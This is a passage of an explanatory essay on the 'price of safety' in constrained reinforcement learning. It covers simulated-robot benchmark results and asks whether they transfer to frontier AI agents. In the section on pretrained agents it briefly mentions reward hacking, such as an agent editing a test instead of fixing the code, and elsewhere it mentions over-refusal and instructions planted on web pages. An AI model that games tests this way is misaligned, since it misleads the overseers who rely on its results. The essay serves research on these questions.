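# Whether the measured price of safety transfers to frontier AI agents

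## What the price of safety is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. A training algorithm repeats this many times and adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward over a run, called the return. In robot control, a common use, the states are positions and joint angles, the actions are motor forces, and the reward might be distance covered.

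Reward alone does not stop a robot from knocking things over on the way to its goal. A designer can subtract points for every collision, but somebody then has to guess how many points a collision is worth, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that such a penalty does not guarantee that the agent keeps the rule. Most work on safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps the harm in a separate account. The usual framework, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, is the constrained Markov decision process: a decision problem in which an agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. In symbols:

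$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ the return it earns on average, $J_C(\pi)$ the total cost it runs up on average, and $d$ the cost threshold, the highest total cost the agent may incur. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before.)

A cost function is a rule that assigns a number, the cost, to each unsafe state or action. In experiments with simulated robots, a programmer writes that rule by hand. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used suite of such tasks, in which a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazardous patch of floor, bumps into a pillar or displaces a fragile vase. In the velocity tasks, the cost is computed from the robot's speed. Computing these costs takes no judgement, because the simulator holds the exact position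 of every object.

The threshold limits the average cost across runs, so with $d = 25$, a robot that runs up a cost of 0 in half its runs and 50 in the other half complies. Kushwaha and colleagues list several stricter kinds of limit: one that holds at every step, one on the worst few per cent of runs, and one on the probability of failure, which fits the same formula if the cost is 1 on entering a failed state and 0 otherwise. They also distinguish safety in the finished policy from safe exploration, which means keeping violations low while the agent is learning. A price of safety is hard to interpret without knowing which of these requirements the agent had to meet.

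### From one price to a curve

The price of safety is the task performance an agent loses when it must meet a stated safety level, compared with the same agent trained or run without that requirement. For example, a hypothetical parcel-fetching robot with no cost limit earns 20 units of reward per run and incurs a safety cost of 60. With a cost limit of 25, it earns 12 units and incurs a cost of 25. The price of safety is therefore 8 units of reward, or 40% of its unconstrained reward.

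The percentage is convenient, and some experimenters build it into their method. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight penalty weights and sets the ceiling at the largest one up to which the return stays above 75% of the unpenalised return. In effect, this limits the price to 25%. But a percentage depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If the parcel robot received 100 extra points per run regardless of what it did, the two returns would become 120 and 112. The behaviour would be the same and the loss would still be 8 units, but the price would drop from 40% to under 7%.

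Each threshold gives one price, and varying the threshold gives the trade-off curve, the best task performance reached at each safety level. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) estimates this curve for eight tasks from the suite by training policies under 25 penalty weights, ten times each, and plotting return against cost. A slightly tighter limit takes away a lot of return where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat.

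The curve is flat above a threshold of 60, because the parcel robot incurs a cost of 60 when unconstrained. A threshold of 80 therefore changes nothing. A constraint is binding if it changes the best policy, and a constraint that does not bind has no price. An experiment that finds a price of zero may only have set a limit that the agent was never going to reach.

Theory also shows that the curve of best achievable reward against the cost threshold is concave, so the tighter the threshold already is, the more reward is lost with each further unit of tightening. Suppose that the parcel robot's two policies are the best possible at their levels of cost, and toss a coin before each run to choose between them. The average cost is then 42.5 and the average reward 16, so the best policy at a threshold of 42.5 must earn at least 16. The same argument works for any two points on the curve, so the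 curve never falls below the straight line between them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves the general result, provided that at least one policy meets all the constraints with some margin.

### The multiplier as a price

Most trainers meet the threshold by way of a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost during constrained training. They replace the constrained problem with the quantity

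$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

For any fixed multiplier $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which the reward at each step is reduced by $\lambda$ times the cost. The algorithm improves the policy for a while, compares its cost with $d$, raises $\lambda$ if the cost is too high or lowers it if the cost is below $d$, and repeats. The threshold therefore determines the penalty, so the designer no longer has to guess it.

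At the optimum, the multiplier equals the reward gained by loosening the threshold by one unit, which is the slope of the trade-off curve at that point. Kushwaha and colleagues call it a price for this reason. It is zero whenever the best policy meets the constraint with slack. The same idea applies to limits on things other than harm. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, with budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). There, the multiplier on tokens is the accuracy that one more token would add.

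A slope is a marginal price, though, and the price of safety is a total. The two are linked. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ no policy scores higher on $L$ than the constrained optimum does, and that includes the policy which is best without any constraint. Writing $C_u$ for the cost of that unconstrained policy and rearranging gives

$$\text{price of safety}\;\le\;\lambda^*\,(C_u-d)$$

The parcel robot's cost falls by 35 and its reward by 8, so the multiplier at a threshold of 25 must be at least 8/35, or about 0.23 units of reward per unit of cost. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the same property of the multiplier to work out how the optimal reward varies with the cost budget.

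Not every multiplier in a training log measures the price of safety. During training, the multiplier is a control signal that is still adjusting. In the navigation and velocity tasks of *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, it peaks on average within the first three episodes and then slowly declines. Rescaling can also change a multiplier's units. Spoor and colleagues rescale the training signals so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight, which stabilizes training but means that their multipliers are no longer in units of reward per unit of cost.

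### True price and measured price

So far the argument has assumed the best policies that exist, and nobody observes those. An experimenter has two trained policies, and each training algorithm falls short of the best by some unknown amount. Let $J^*_u$ be the best possible return without the constraint and $J^*_d$ the best possible return at threshold $d$. The true price is the gap between the two. The measured price is the gap between the returns that the trainers reached:

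$$\text{measured price}=(J^*_u-J^*_d)+\text{constrained trainer's shortfall}-\text{unconstrained trainer's shortfall}$$

We can now drop the assumption that the parcel robot's two policies were the best available. If the best unconstrained policy would earn 21 and the best policy at a threshold of 25 would earn 15, the true price is 6. The trained policies earn 20 and 12, which fall short of the best by 1 and 3, so the measured price is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. A quarter of that is an artefact of training.

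The true price cannot be negative, because every policy that meets the threshold is also available to an agent without one, and removing options cannot raise a maximum. A measured price, however, can easily be negative. If the unconstrained trainer gets stuck at 11, ten short of its best, while the constrained one reaches 12, the measured price is 6 + 3 − 10 = −1. This can happen if, for example, a penalty for crashing steers a robot away from dead ends early in training. It still shows that the unconstrained agent was badly trained, and a better trainer would remove the apparent bonus. An unconstrained agent can also score below a constrained one because the training reward is a poor stand-in for the task performance reported afterwards. That difference, too, counts as part of the unconstrained trainer's shortfall.

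These shortfalls are large enough to matter, judging by one comparison in Spoor and colleagues. Two ways of updating the multiplier both kept a robot's average cost under 25 on the same task, but one earned a reward of 46.1 and the other 41.8. The weaker method's results varied a great deal over its ten runs, so the exact gap is not very reliable, but none of it is a true price of safety. Trainers can also make the penalty too strong. The method in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns from recorded data, puts a cap on the multiplier. Raising the cap from 2 to 10 brought a simulated drone's cost from more than 13 times its threshold down to zero, but in a task where the cost was already low, the large cap could reduce the reward by penalising the agent too heavily.

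An opposite error arises when the constrained policy fails to meet its constraint. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, one method that Spoor and colleagues tested earned a reward of 22.3 at an average cost of 27.5, while another earned 6.6 at an average cost of 9.1. The first looks far better if only rewards are compared, although it exceeded the limit. A measured price of safety can therefore be interpreted only alongside the safety level that the agent reached.

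The curve's shape offers a partial check on the measurement. Spoor and colleagues found that the curve for a simulated hopping robot is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A concave curve cannot steepen again, so at least part of that bend probably comes from imperfect training or the smoothing of noisy results, not from the task.

### What the price is paid in

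In simulation the price comes in units of reward, which have no meaning outside the task. For systems that people use, it can take other forms:

- Task success, the share of assigned tasks that the agent completes. This is the usual unit for agents that run on language models. For language models more generally, researchers speak of an alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety or alignment training.
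- Over-refusal, which is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A test set with no borderline requests in it will miss this entirely.
- Compute, for instance when a second model checks every action before it runs.
- Delay. An agent that waits for a person to approve each risky step may finish exactly the same work a day later.
- Restricted access, when a developer offers a system or one of its abilities only to selected users. The loss falls on people who never get to run the agent, so no benchmark score contains it.

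There is no agreed way to convert one of these into another, and designers can shift the price of safety between them. For example, adding a human approval step to a coding agent might delay its work without changing its task success, so measuring only task success would miss the whole price.

### Frontier agents

A frontier agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's internal software, over many steps. It is built on one of the most capable pretrained models, which have learned from an enormous body of text before anyone trains them to act. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a payment system may read files, search documentation, edit code, run tests and try again, over hundreds of steps, under an instruction such as "do not touch customer records".

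The simplest robot in the suite from Ji and colleagues moves on a flat plane and has two controls, one for turning and one for pushing forwards or backwards. Spoor and colleagues train it from scratch for 35 million time steps. Removing the constraint only requires setting the weight on cost to zero and running the program again. A run takes roughly 23 hours on one processor core, which is why their study could include 2,480 runs.

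Little of that carries over directly. A frontier agent's actions are commands and sentences, and the list of possible harms is endless. Nobody can write its cost function as a formula over positions and speeds, so the constraint is either a sentence that the agent has to interpret or a cost model, which is trained on human judgements of harm and replaces the hand-written rule. The comparison case is also less clear, because the model learned from text full of human rules and warnings, so an agent without safety training still has some restraint. A developer also seems very unlikely to train a frontier model 25 times to draw one curve.

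Do the results from simulated control transfer to frontier agents, in size or at least in direction? And does the price grow or shrink as agents become more capable? The second question needs careful wording because capability affects what an agent earns both with and without the limit. If a better parcel robot earned 30 without the limit and 21 with it, the price would have risen from 8 units to 9 but fallen from 40% to 30% of earnings without the limit.

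## What simulated control experiments found

Many measurements of how much performance simulated robots lose when they are made safer come from two related suites of tasks. OpenAI released one of them, Safety Gym, in 2019, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared several training methods on it. The suite has three robots: Point, a simple robot with two controls; Car, which steers by driving two wheels at different speeds; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of marked spots, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a marked spot. The robot earns reward for progress and for each success.

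The robot has to avoid hazard zones, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called "gremlins". Each pairing of robot and task comes in a level 1 version with some of these and a level 2 version with many, which makes 18 tasks. The simulator rearranges the layout before every run, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route. Each time step with any unsafe contact counts as one violation. A run lasts 1,000 steps and the usual threshold is 25 violations, so a robot that complies spends at most 2.5% of its time in violation on average. The count ignores severity, so ten steps inside a hazard zone count the same as ten separate collisions.

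Safety-Gymnasium, the successor that Ji and colleagues built, keeps the same robots, tasks and threshold of 25. It adds an ant-like robot, a racing car, and tasks in which the robot must run in a circle between walls or stay under a speed limit.

### How the training methods enforce the limit

PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In each round of training in Safety Gym, the Point or Car robot acts for 30,000 time steps. The algorithm then updates the policy and the multiplier, stopping the policy update early if the new policy drifts too far from the old one. The multiplier reacts only to violations that have already happened, so the rate of violations tends to swing above and below the limit. Ji and colleagues start the multiplier at 0.001, so their robots begin training with almost no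 constraint.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and others published in 2017, instead puts the limit inside every update:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\hat J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi)\le d,\;\; D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The hats mark estimates from data that the current policy $\pi_k$ has just produced, $D$ measures how differently two policies act, and $\delta$ caps that difference. At each update, CPO looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and within the cost limit, and it recalculates the penalty on cost from scratch. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. This bounds the worst violation in theory, but CPO relies on approximations of reward and cost, and Ray and colleagues found that the approximation errors kept it from fully meeting the limit on nearly all of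 their tasks. The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, although they have no such guarantee.

### Prices on three tasks

Ji and colleagues report reward and cost for 46 single-robot tasks at a threshold of 25. The table below shows three of them, with Car Goal and Doggo Goal at level 1. In Ant Velocity, the ant earns more reward the faster it moves, but it must stay within a speed limit. The price is the reward lost compared with unconstrained PPO.

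| Task | Training method | Reward | Cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | PPO, no limit | 32.6 | 58.9 | |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 9.8 | 18.0 (55%) |
| | CPO | 26.2 | 40.7 | none: over the limit |
| Doggo Goal | PPO, no limit | 43.1 | 57.1 | |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.0 | 0.0 | 41.1 (95%) |
| | CPO | 12.7 | 12.4 | 30.4 (70%) |
| Ant Velocity | PPO, no limit | 5,900 | 944 | |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,222 | 5.4 | 2,678 (45%) |
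| | CPO | 3,117 | 14.1 | 2,783 (47%) |

Of the three measured losses in reward, the one for Ant Velocity is probably the most trustworthy. The task rewards speed and the limit restricts it, so some large loss is unavoidable. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained methods on this task, and seven earned between 3,071 and 3,297. They could all be missing a much better policy, but the loss seems to depend little on which method the experimenter picked.

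In Doggo Goal, by contrast, PPO-Lagrangian's robot had no violations and almost no reward (2.0), as a robot that barely moves would. In the original suite, Ray and colleagues also found that Doggo learned to walk well without a limit, but that the constrained methods struggled to teach it to walk safely. CPO earned 12.7 within the limit, so at least 10.7 of the 41.1 points of reward that PPO-Lagrangian lost were due to a failure of training.

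### How far the price varies

Changing only the task can move the price of safety across most of its range. For PPO-Lagrangian with the Car robot at level 1, Ji and colleagues' figures give a price of 18% for running in a circle, 55% for Goal and 99% for Button. The robot stayed within the safety limit in all three tasks. Button is hard because the robot has to approach objects it is penalised for touching, while other objects, called gremlins, move around between them.

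The price of safety also depends heavily on the number of hazards. From level 1 to level 2 of Car Goal, the unconstrained robot's reward falls only from 32.6 to 31.6, because it drives through the extra hazards, and its cost rises from 59 to 216. The reward of the robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian falls from 14.6 to 0.6. The price therefore rises from 55% to 98%, with the same robot, task and threshold.

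Ray and colleagues found the same thing when they averaged results across the original 18 tasks. They also ran trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a relative of PPO that strictly caps the size of each update, with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The next table gives the share of reward each Lagrangian method lost relative to its unconstrained version.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
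|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 76% | 70% |
| Level 1 | 65% | 55% |
| Level 2 | 87% | 86% |
| Point | 65% | 61% |
| Car | 63% | 68% |
| Doggo | 100% | 92% |

Car is harder to control than Point but has about the same price, so the bottom rows don't show that the price of safety rises with a robot's complexity. Doggo's price is high mostly because the constrained methods did not learn to walk, even though Doggo trained for 100 million steps and the other robots for 10 million. The table omits CPO because it didn't keep to the limit. On average, CPO kept 78% of unconstrained PPO's reward, but also 59% of its cost above the threshold.

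*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) broadens the evidence beyond three robots and a handful of obstacles, which are a narrow basis for any general claim. Its benchmark includes robot arms, flying drones and a two-legged walker with ten joint torques to control. The tasks include chasing, defending an area and reaching for points in three dimensions, and the eight kinds of constraint differ in whether an obstacle moves and whether a robot can pass through it. Some of its training methods also add a safety layer, which replaces the policy's proposed action with a nearby one that it predicts to be safe.

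In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues also make the comparison fairer by building seven constrained methods on the same unconstrained algorithm, TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. If one of them earns less reward than plain TRPO, the gap cannot come from a different underlying algorithm. The table for Car Goal, Doggo Goal and Ant Velocity compares CPO with PPO, although CPO extends TRPO, so a gap there could come partly from the different underlying algorithm.

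### A tolerance of zero

An average cost of 25 may be acceptable for wear and tear, but not for hitting people. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the threshold to zero in *SB-TRPO* and trained ten existing methods and one of their own on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at level 2. Besides reward and cost, they report the share of runs with no violations, which I think is easier to interpret than an average cost.

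On level 2 of Car Goal, no method was both safe and useful. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, had the most clean runs, 89%, but its average reward was −2.1. CPO had 82% clean runs and an average reward of −0.9. These rewards are negative because the robot loses points for moving away from the goal, and videos of both methods show the car avoiding the area where the task takes place. CUP earned 6.1, but only 15% of its runs were clean. Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, earned 2.1 with 66% clean runs. They did not train an unconstrained robot, but Ji and colleagues' unconstrained car earned 31.6 on this task. As a rough comparison across the two studies, SB-TRPO's car earned over 90% less reward than the unconstrained car and still broke the rule in a third of its runs.

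Some training methods can meet a zero-tolerance safety requirement on easier tasks. In a task where a one-legged hopping robot has to stay under a speed limit, CPO, SB-TRPO and a third method, FOCOPS, stayed under the limit in essentially every run and scored between 860 and 970. C-TRPO was just as safe but scored 4, so nearly all of the difference in score is due to the training method.

Wagner and colleagues explain why the standard methods do badly when the cost limit is zero. Cost can never fall below zero, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. If it starts too low, the robot stays unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, nothing brings it back down. CPO, by contrast, spends much of its training on recovery steps. If a robot sometimes breaks things in a room where it could earn reward, the quickest way to reduce breakages is to stop entering the room, but then it never learns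 how to behave inside. SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring only part of the largest cost reduction available at each update, 75% in the main experiments, and using the remaining freedom to increase reward.

Results also depend heavily on where the limit is set. When Wagner and colleagues loosened CPO's limit from 0 to 15 on a task where the car drives in a circle, CPO's reward from clean runs rose from about 1 to 8.3, but the share of clean runs fell from 99% to 54%. SB-TRPO earned 7.5 on the same task with 99% clean runs, so CPO's reward at a limit of 0 was much lower than that level of safety required.

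### Safety while the robot is still learning

All of these prices were measured on finished policies. Safety Gym had a broader aim that included safety during training. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. Measuring only the final policy doesn't show whether training was safe, since a robot that crashed constantly in training can still drive perfectly afterwards.

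Ray and colleagues therefore also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of time steps. A rate of 0.025 matches the threshold of 25 per run. A robot that trains at this rate for 10 million steps still spends 250,000 of them in violation. Ray and colleagues point out that methods of this type cannot do much better, because they have no memory of old data and no model of the world, so they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them. Ray and colleagues rank compliant methods by both final reward and cost rate but do not convert one into the other, so the benchmark gives no single figure for the trade-off.

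The cost rate also hides how violations are distributed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give the example of two paths with similar total cost. One cuts deep into a forbidden zone and stays there for 8 steps in a row, while the other repeatedly touches the edge and never stays for more than 3. Their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, separates the two. For a batch $D$ of training runs, they compute

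$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken streak of unsafe steps in run $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the length of the run. If both paths lasted 50 steps, they would score 0.16 and 0.06. Eckel and colleagues then average over batches, separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour late on cannot hide a dangerous start.

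They argue that long violations do more harm and that the robot learns from brief ones where the boundary is. This makes sense for heat, radiation or speeding, but less so for fragile objects, where eight separate collisions could easily be worse than leaning on one vase for eight steps.

### How much of the price is weak training

In these experiments, the experimenter controls the constraint and the simulator applies the cost function without error. So if the two versions share an underlying algorithm and the reward falls by more than the noise between runs, the constraint caused the fall. But the comparison doesn't show whether the constraint lowered the best achievable reward or only made the robot harder to train.

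Car Goal at level 1 shows how large the second effect can be. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 27.5 there at a cost of 27.3, just over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 14.6 at a cost of 9.8. Randomly assigning the TRPO-Lagrangian policy to 87% of runs and the PPO-Lagrangian policy to the rest would give an average reward of 25.8 at an average cost of 25, which is within the limit. The price compared with unconstrained PPO would then be 6.8 instead of 18.0. If Ji and colleagues' averages are accurate, more than 60% of PPO-Lagrangian's measured price on this task comes from weak training.

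Sometimes the unconstrained robot is poorly trained and earns less than a constrained one. On the racing car's Goal task at level 1, unconstrained PPO earned 11.3 at a cost of 106, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 13.4 at a cost of 19, for a price of −2.1. The gap is wider on a level 2 task where Point runs in a circle. RCPO, a constrained method, earned 83.4 at a cost of 7.4, while unconstrained PPO earned 54.4. Ray and colleagues tuned their methods by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each method could do.

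A common base such as GUARD's removes the mismatch between algorithms, but every method built on it can still share the same weakness. A task with a known best solution makes a shortfall directly visible. Eckel and colleagues designed one in which an agent on a flat surface has to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden disc without entering it. The best legal position is inside a corridor cut into the disc. Of the five methods they trained on this task, only one settled in the corridor while keeping to the cost limit at level 1, and none did at levels 2 and 3, where extra cut-outs create dead ends.

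## Arguments for and against carrying the control results over to frontier agents

Ji and colleagues' car lost 55% of its reward in the Goal task when it had to stay within a cost limit. A developer who forbids a coding agent to touch customer records should almost certainly not conclude from this that the agent will complete about half as many tasks. Some of the reasons rule out only applying the number to coding agents, while others also rule out the general lesson that a reader might take from it.

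### What the benchmark authors claimed

The researchers who developed this framework claimed much more for it than for the numbers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including safe exploration. They proposed starting with toy environments, such as a room full of vases through which an agent has to move a block, and then moving to real environments, where they expected more complexity and more varied side effects. Eventually, they wanted to see methods succeed in entirely new applications. Experiments still had to show that the methods transferred. They also warned that agents can overfit to the peculiar dangers of one simulator, and asked for a suite of environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls, both physical and abstract.

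Safety Gym, which Dario Amodei co-wrote three years later, contains only physical dangers. Ray and colleagues say its obstacles are inspired by practical problems in robotics but don't simulate them exactly. But they call constrained reinforcement learning itself a natural and universally relevant way to formulate safety requirements. Their examples of where agents need such requirements include power grids, recommender systems and programs that answer questions about medical emergencies. In its release post, OpenAI mentions internet-based tasks as well as robotics, and expects that developers will one day measure the safety of systems as they now measure accuracy.

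Both texts list transfer among the open problems. Ray and colleagues suggest moving a trained agent to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements, or keeping the safety requirements and changing the task. Even these experiments would only test whether an agent's behaviour carries over between simulated environments, which is a smaller step than applying control results from a robot to a language model.

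### When an effect measured in one place holds in another

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who work on causal inference, developed a theory of this problem in the early 2010s. They call an effect transportable if a researcher can calculate it for a new setting from experiments in the old one plus mere observation of the new one, without repeating the experiment. In the simplest case, the formula is

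$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means that an experimenter imposes the safety limit $x$, $y$ is the reward, and $z$ is the set of features that differ between the two settings. The star marks the new setting. The formula takes the effect at each value of $z$ in the old setting and weights it by how common that value is in the new one. It is valid only if, once $z$ is fixed, no other difference between the settings changes how the limit affects reward.

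In Ray and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian's average price of safety was 65% on level 1 tasks and 87% on level 2 tasks, which have more hazards. Suppose a new collection uses the same robots and tasks, with four level 1 versions for every level 2 version. Its predicted price is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 87%, or about 69%, which can be calculated without training another robot.

Reweighting earlier results also fails to predict the price for a new robot. The price was 65% for Point and 63% for Car, so any weighted average lies between those figures, but Doggo's price was 100%. The constrained methods struggled to teach Doggo to walk safely, so the robot's body changes how the limit affects reward. No reweighting of results from robots without legs could have predicted that. If a price can fail to carry over from a car to a four-legged robot in the same simulator, a prediction for a language model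 needs a strong argument that it won't fail in a similar way. There are five reasons to expect that it will.

### The cost function is hand-written

In Safety Gym, the cost signal is 1 if the robot is touching something it shouldn't and 0 otherwise. No variable in the computer records whether a coding agent has broken the rule "do not exceed your authority". An agent that deletes a file may be doing what the user asked or destroying a colleague's work, and the command is identical in both cases. The difference depends on who owns the file, what the user said an hour earlier and what they would have said if asked.

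Several papers raise this objection. Amodei and colleagues noted that designers can protect a robot helicopter by hard-coding a climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They thought designers were unlikely to be able to hard-code against every failure of an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Dong, Zhu and colleagues argue in *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) that cost functions take expertise to write, seldom carry over to new tasks and usually cover a single object or moment. Such functions would miss a rule against driving after drinking wine, for example, because it depends on two events and their order. Chua, Wang and Yao, in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025), call it unrealistic to assume that designers know the constraints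 perfectly in advance.

The sharp line between accidents and acceptable behaviour may exist only in simple tasks. Aray, a LessWrong commenter who worked on Safety Gym, tentatively predicted that it would give way to a spectrum. For example, a robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but designers would also like it to avoid motions that wear out its joints. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah doubted that the usual idea of safe exploration makes sense for powerful AI systems, because it relies on an engineer outside the system to judge what counts as a mistake.

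The price of safety is hard to carry over to frontier agents because it measures the performance an agent gives up to meet a rule as represented by the agent or its cost model. If the cost model flags harmless actions, the price includes over-refusal. If it misses harmful ones, the price looks low because some of the harm is still happening. Neither error occurs in the simulator.

An experiment could refute this premise by training agents on the same tasks with a hand-written cost function and with a learned or verbal one, and finding that both versions give up the same amount of reward at the same true rate of violations. Dong and colleagues report comparable rewards and fewer violations with a text-based substitute, but they tested it on navigation and grid tasks, where a correct hand-written cost function exists. A harder test would use a rule like the one about authority, for which people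 would have to judge each violation.

### The states and actions are few and physical

"Few" here refers to the number of controls, between 2 and 12, and the number of kinds of hazard, which is five. A robot can still be in infinitely many states because positions and speeds vary continuously, and Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as high-dimensional. Amodei and colleagues come closest to advocating this premise when they ask for abstract catastrophes as well as physical ones. They did not present this request as an objection to control experiments, most of which came later, so the argument that follows is an inference from how the suites are built.

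A robot in a room usually stays safe by driving around the hazard, so the price of safety depends on the length of the detour. Software tasks have no comparable distances. A coding agent that may not open the production database might find an identical test copy and lose nothing by following the rule, or it might have no other source for the data and be unable to do the task. The price of safety could then cluster at these two extremes, and an average would describe hardly any actual task.

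The time scale also differs. A threshold of 25 applies to a run of 1,000 steps, after which the simulator resets everything. Aray expected such boundaries between episodes to become obsolete, since people learn without them. If an agent works on one company's systems for months, somebody has to choose the period over which to count violations, and a violation can still be doing damage months later.

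The control results don't show whether the number of controls drives the price of safety. Doggo, which has 12 controls, had a much higher price than Point and Car, which have two each, but weak training may explain much of the difference. The premise would be wrong if experimenters found similar prices in rooms and in software after matching how often the rule interferes. Until someone makes that comparison, the premise is more a reason for caution than a demonstrated obstacle to carrying the results over.

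### The agent learns from scratch

An untrained robot does not know that walls are hard. Aray repeats a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times. Ray and colleagues concede that this is true of the kind of algorithm they tested. Amodei and colleagues explained why not every learner has to learn this way. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

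A pretrained language model already has relevant knowledge when it starts learning a new job, so one would expect it to break fewer rules while learning and perhaps also to lose less reward to safety constraints afterwards. In the zero-tolerance experiments, some robots lost their reward by avoiding the whole task area. An agent that starts out competent shouldn't need to avoid so much of it.

This argument has two limits. Books cover general dangers, but many hazards at work are local, such as a harmless-looking script that issues real payments. Prior knowledge also helps an agent find ways to break rules. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer did not intend, to become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex. An agent that acts at random is very unlikely to discover that it can edit a test instead of fixing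 the code. A pretrained agent may therefore have more rewarding but unsafe options to give up, which would raise the price of safety.

Someone could refute the premise by training pretrained and untrained agents in the same environment under the same limit and finding that both groups commit about the same number of violations and lose about the same amount of reward.

### Designers put the hazards in the way

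A benchmark in which safety never conflicts with the task would be useless for comparing safety methods. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained robots partly to confirm that their tasks were not trivially safe. In the Velocity tasks of Ji and colleagues, robots earn reward for speed, and the safety limit caps that speed. In Circle, the reward is highest along a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. These are sensible choices for a test of algorithms, and neither group presents them as a weakness. The objection that they make the measured price of safety uninformative about ordinary work is again an inference from the design.

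If each task counts equally and the price is a share of what the agent achieves there without the rule, the average price is

$$\bar p = q\,p_b$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks in which the constraint binds and $p_b$ is the average price in those tasks. Designers push $q$ towards 1. Suppose that the rule about customer records gets in the way in 4% of a coding agent's jobs and costs 55% of task success in those jobs. The average price is then 2.2%. Safety Gym contains the opposite extreme too, since its level 0 tasks have no hazards at all and a cost limit there would have no price.

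An unconstrained agent can commit many violations even when the price of safety is low. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for its task may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. For example, a robot might knock over a vase in every run because the direct route saves half a second. Forbidding the breakages would add only half a second to each run.

A sample of ordinary agent jobs, chosen without regard to safety, would refute this premise if the rule changed the best plan about as often in those jobs as it does in the benchmarks. Hostile settings may come closer to the benchmark rate than ordinary ones, because an attacker who plants instructions on a web page deliberately puts hazards in the agent's way, as a benchmark designer does.

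### The training methods are weak

More than 60% of PPO-Lagrangian's measured price of safety on Car Goal seems to have come from weak training. Ray and colleagues call for stronger or better-tuned algorithms in their conclusion. They also found that constrained methods made real progress on several tasks with the Point robot, which doesn't have to learn to walk. OpenAI wrote in its post that the hardest tasks may be too difficult for current techniques.

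Frontier developers also have training failures, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size as those behind the control results. Training failures can also make the measured price of safety too low instead of too high, as happens when the unconstrained agent is poorly trained.

This premise is the easiest of the five to check because experimenters can compare several unrelated methods. In Ant Velocity, seven of the eight methods earned about the same reward. The premise is therefore true of some control results and doubtful for others, and anyone who cites a control result should say which kind it is.

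### The case for partial transfer

Supporters of transfer can point out that researchers already use the same mathematics for language models. Chua and colleagues write text generation as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token, and the reward measures helpfulness. Each safety rule, numbered $k$, has its own learned cost function and threshold:

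$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC_k(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le H_k\;\text{ for every }k$$

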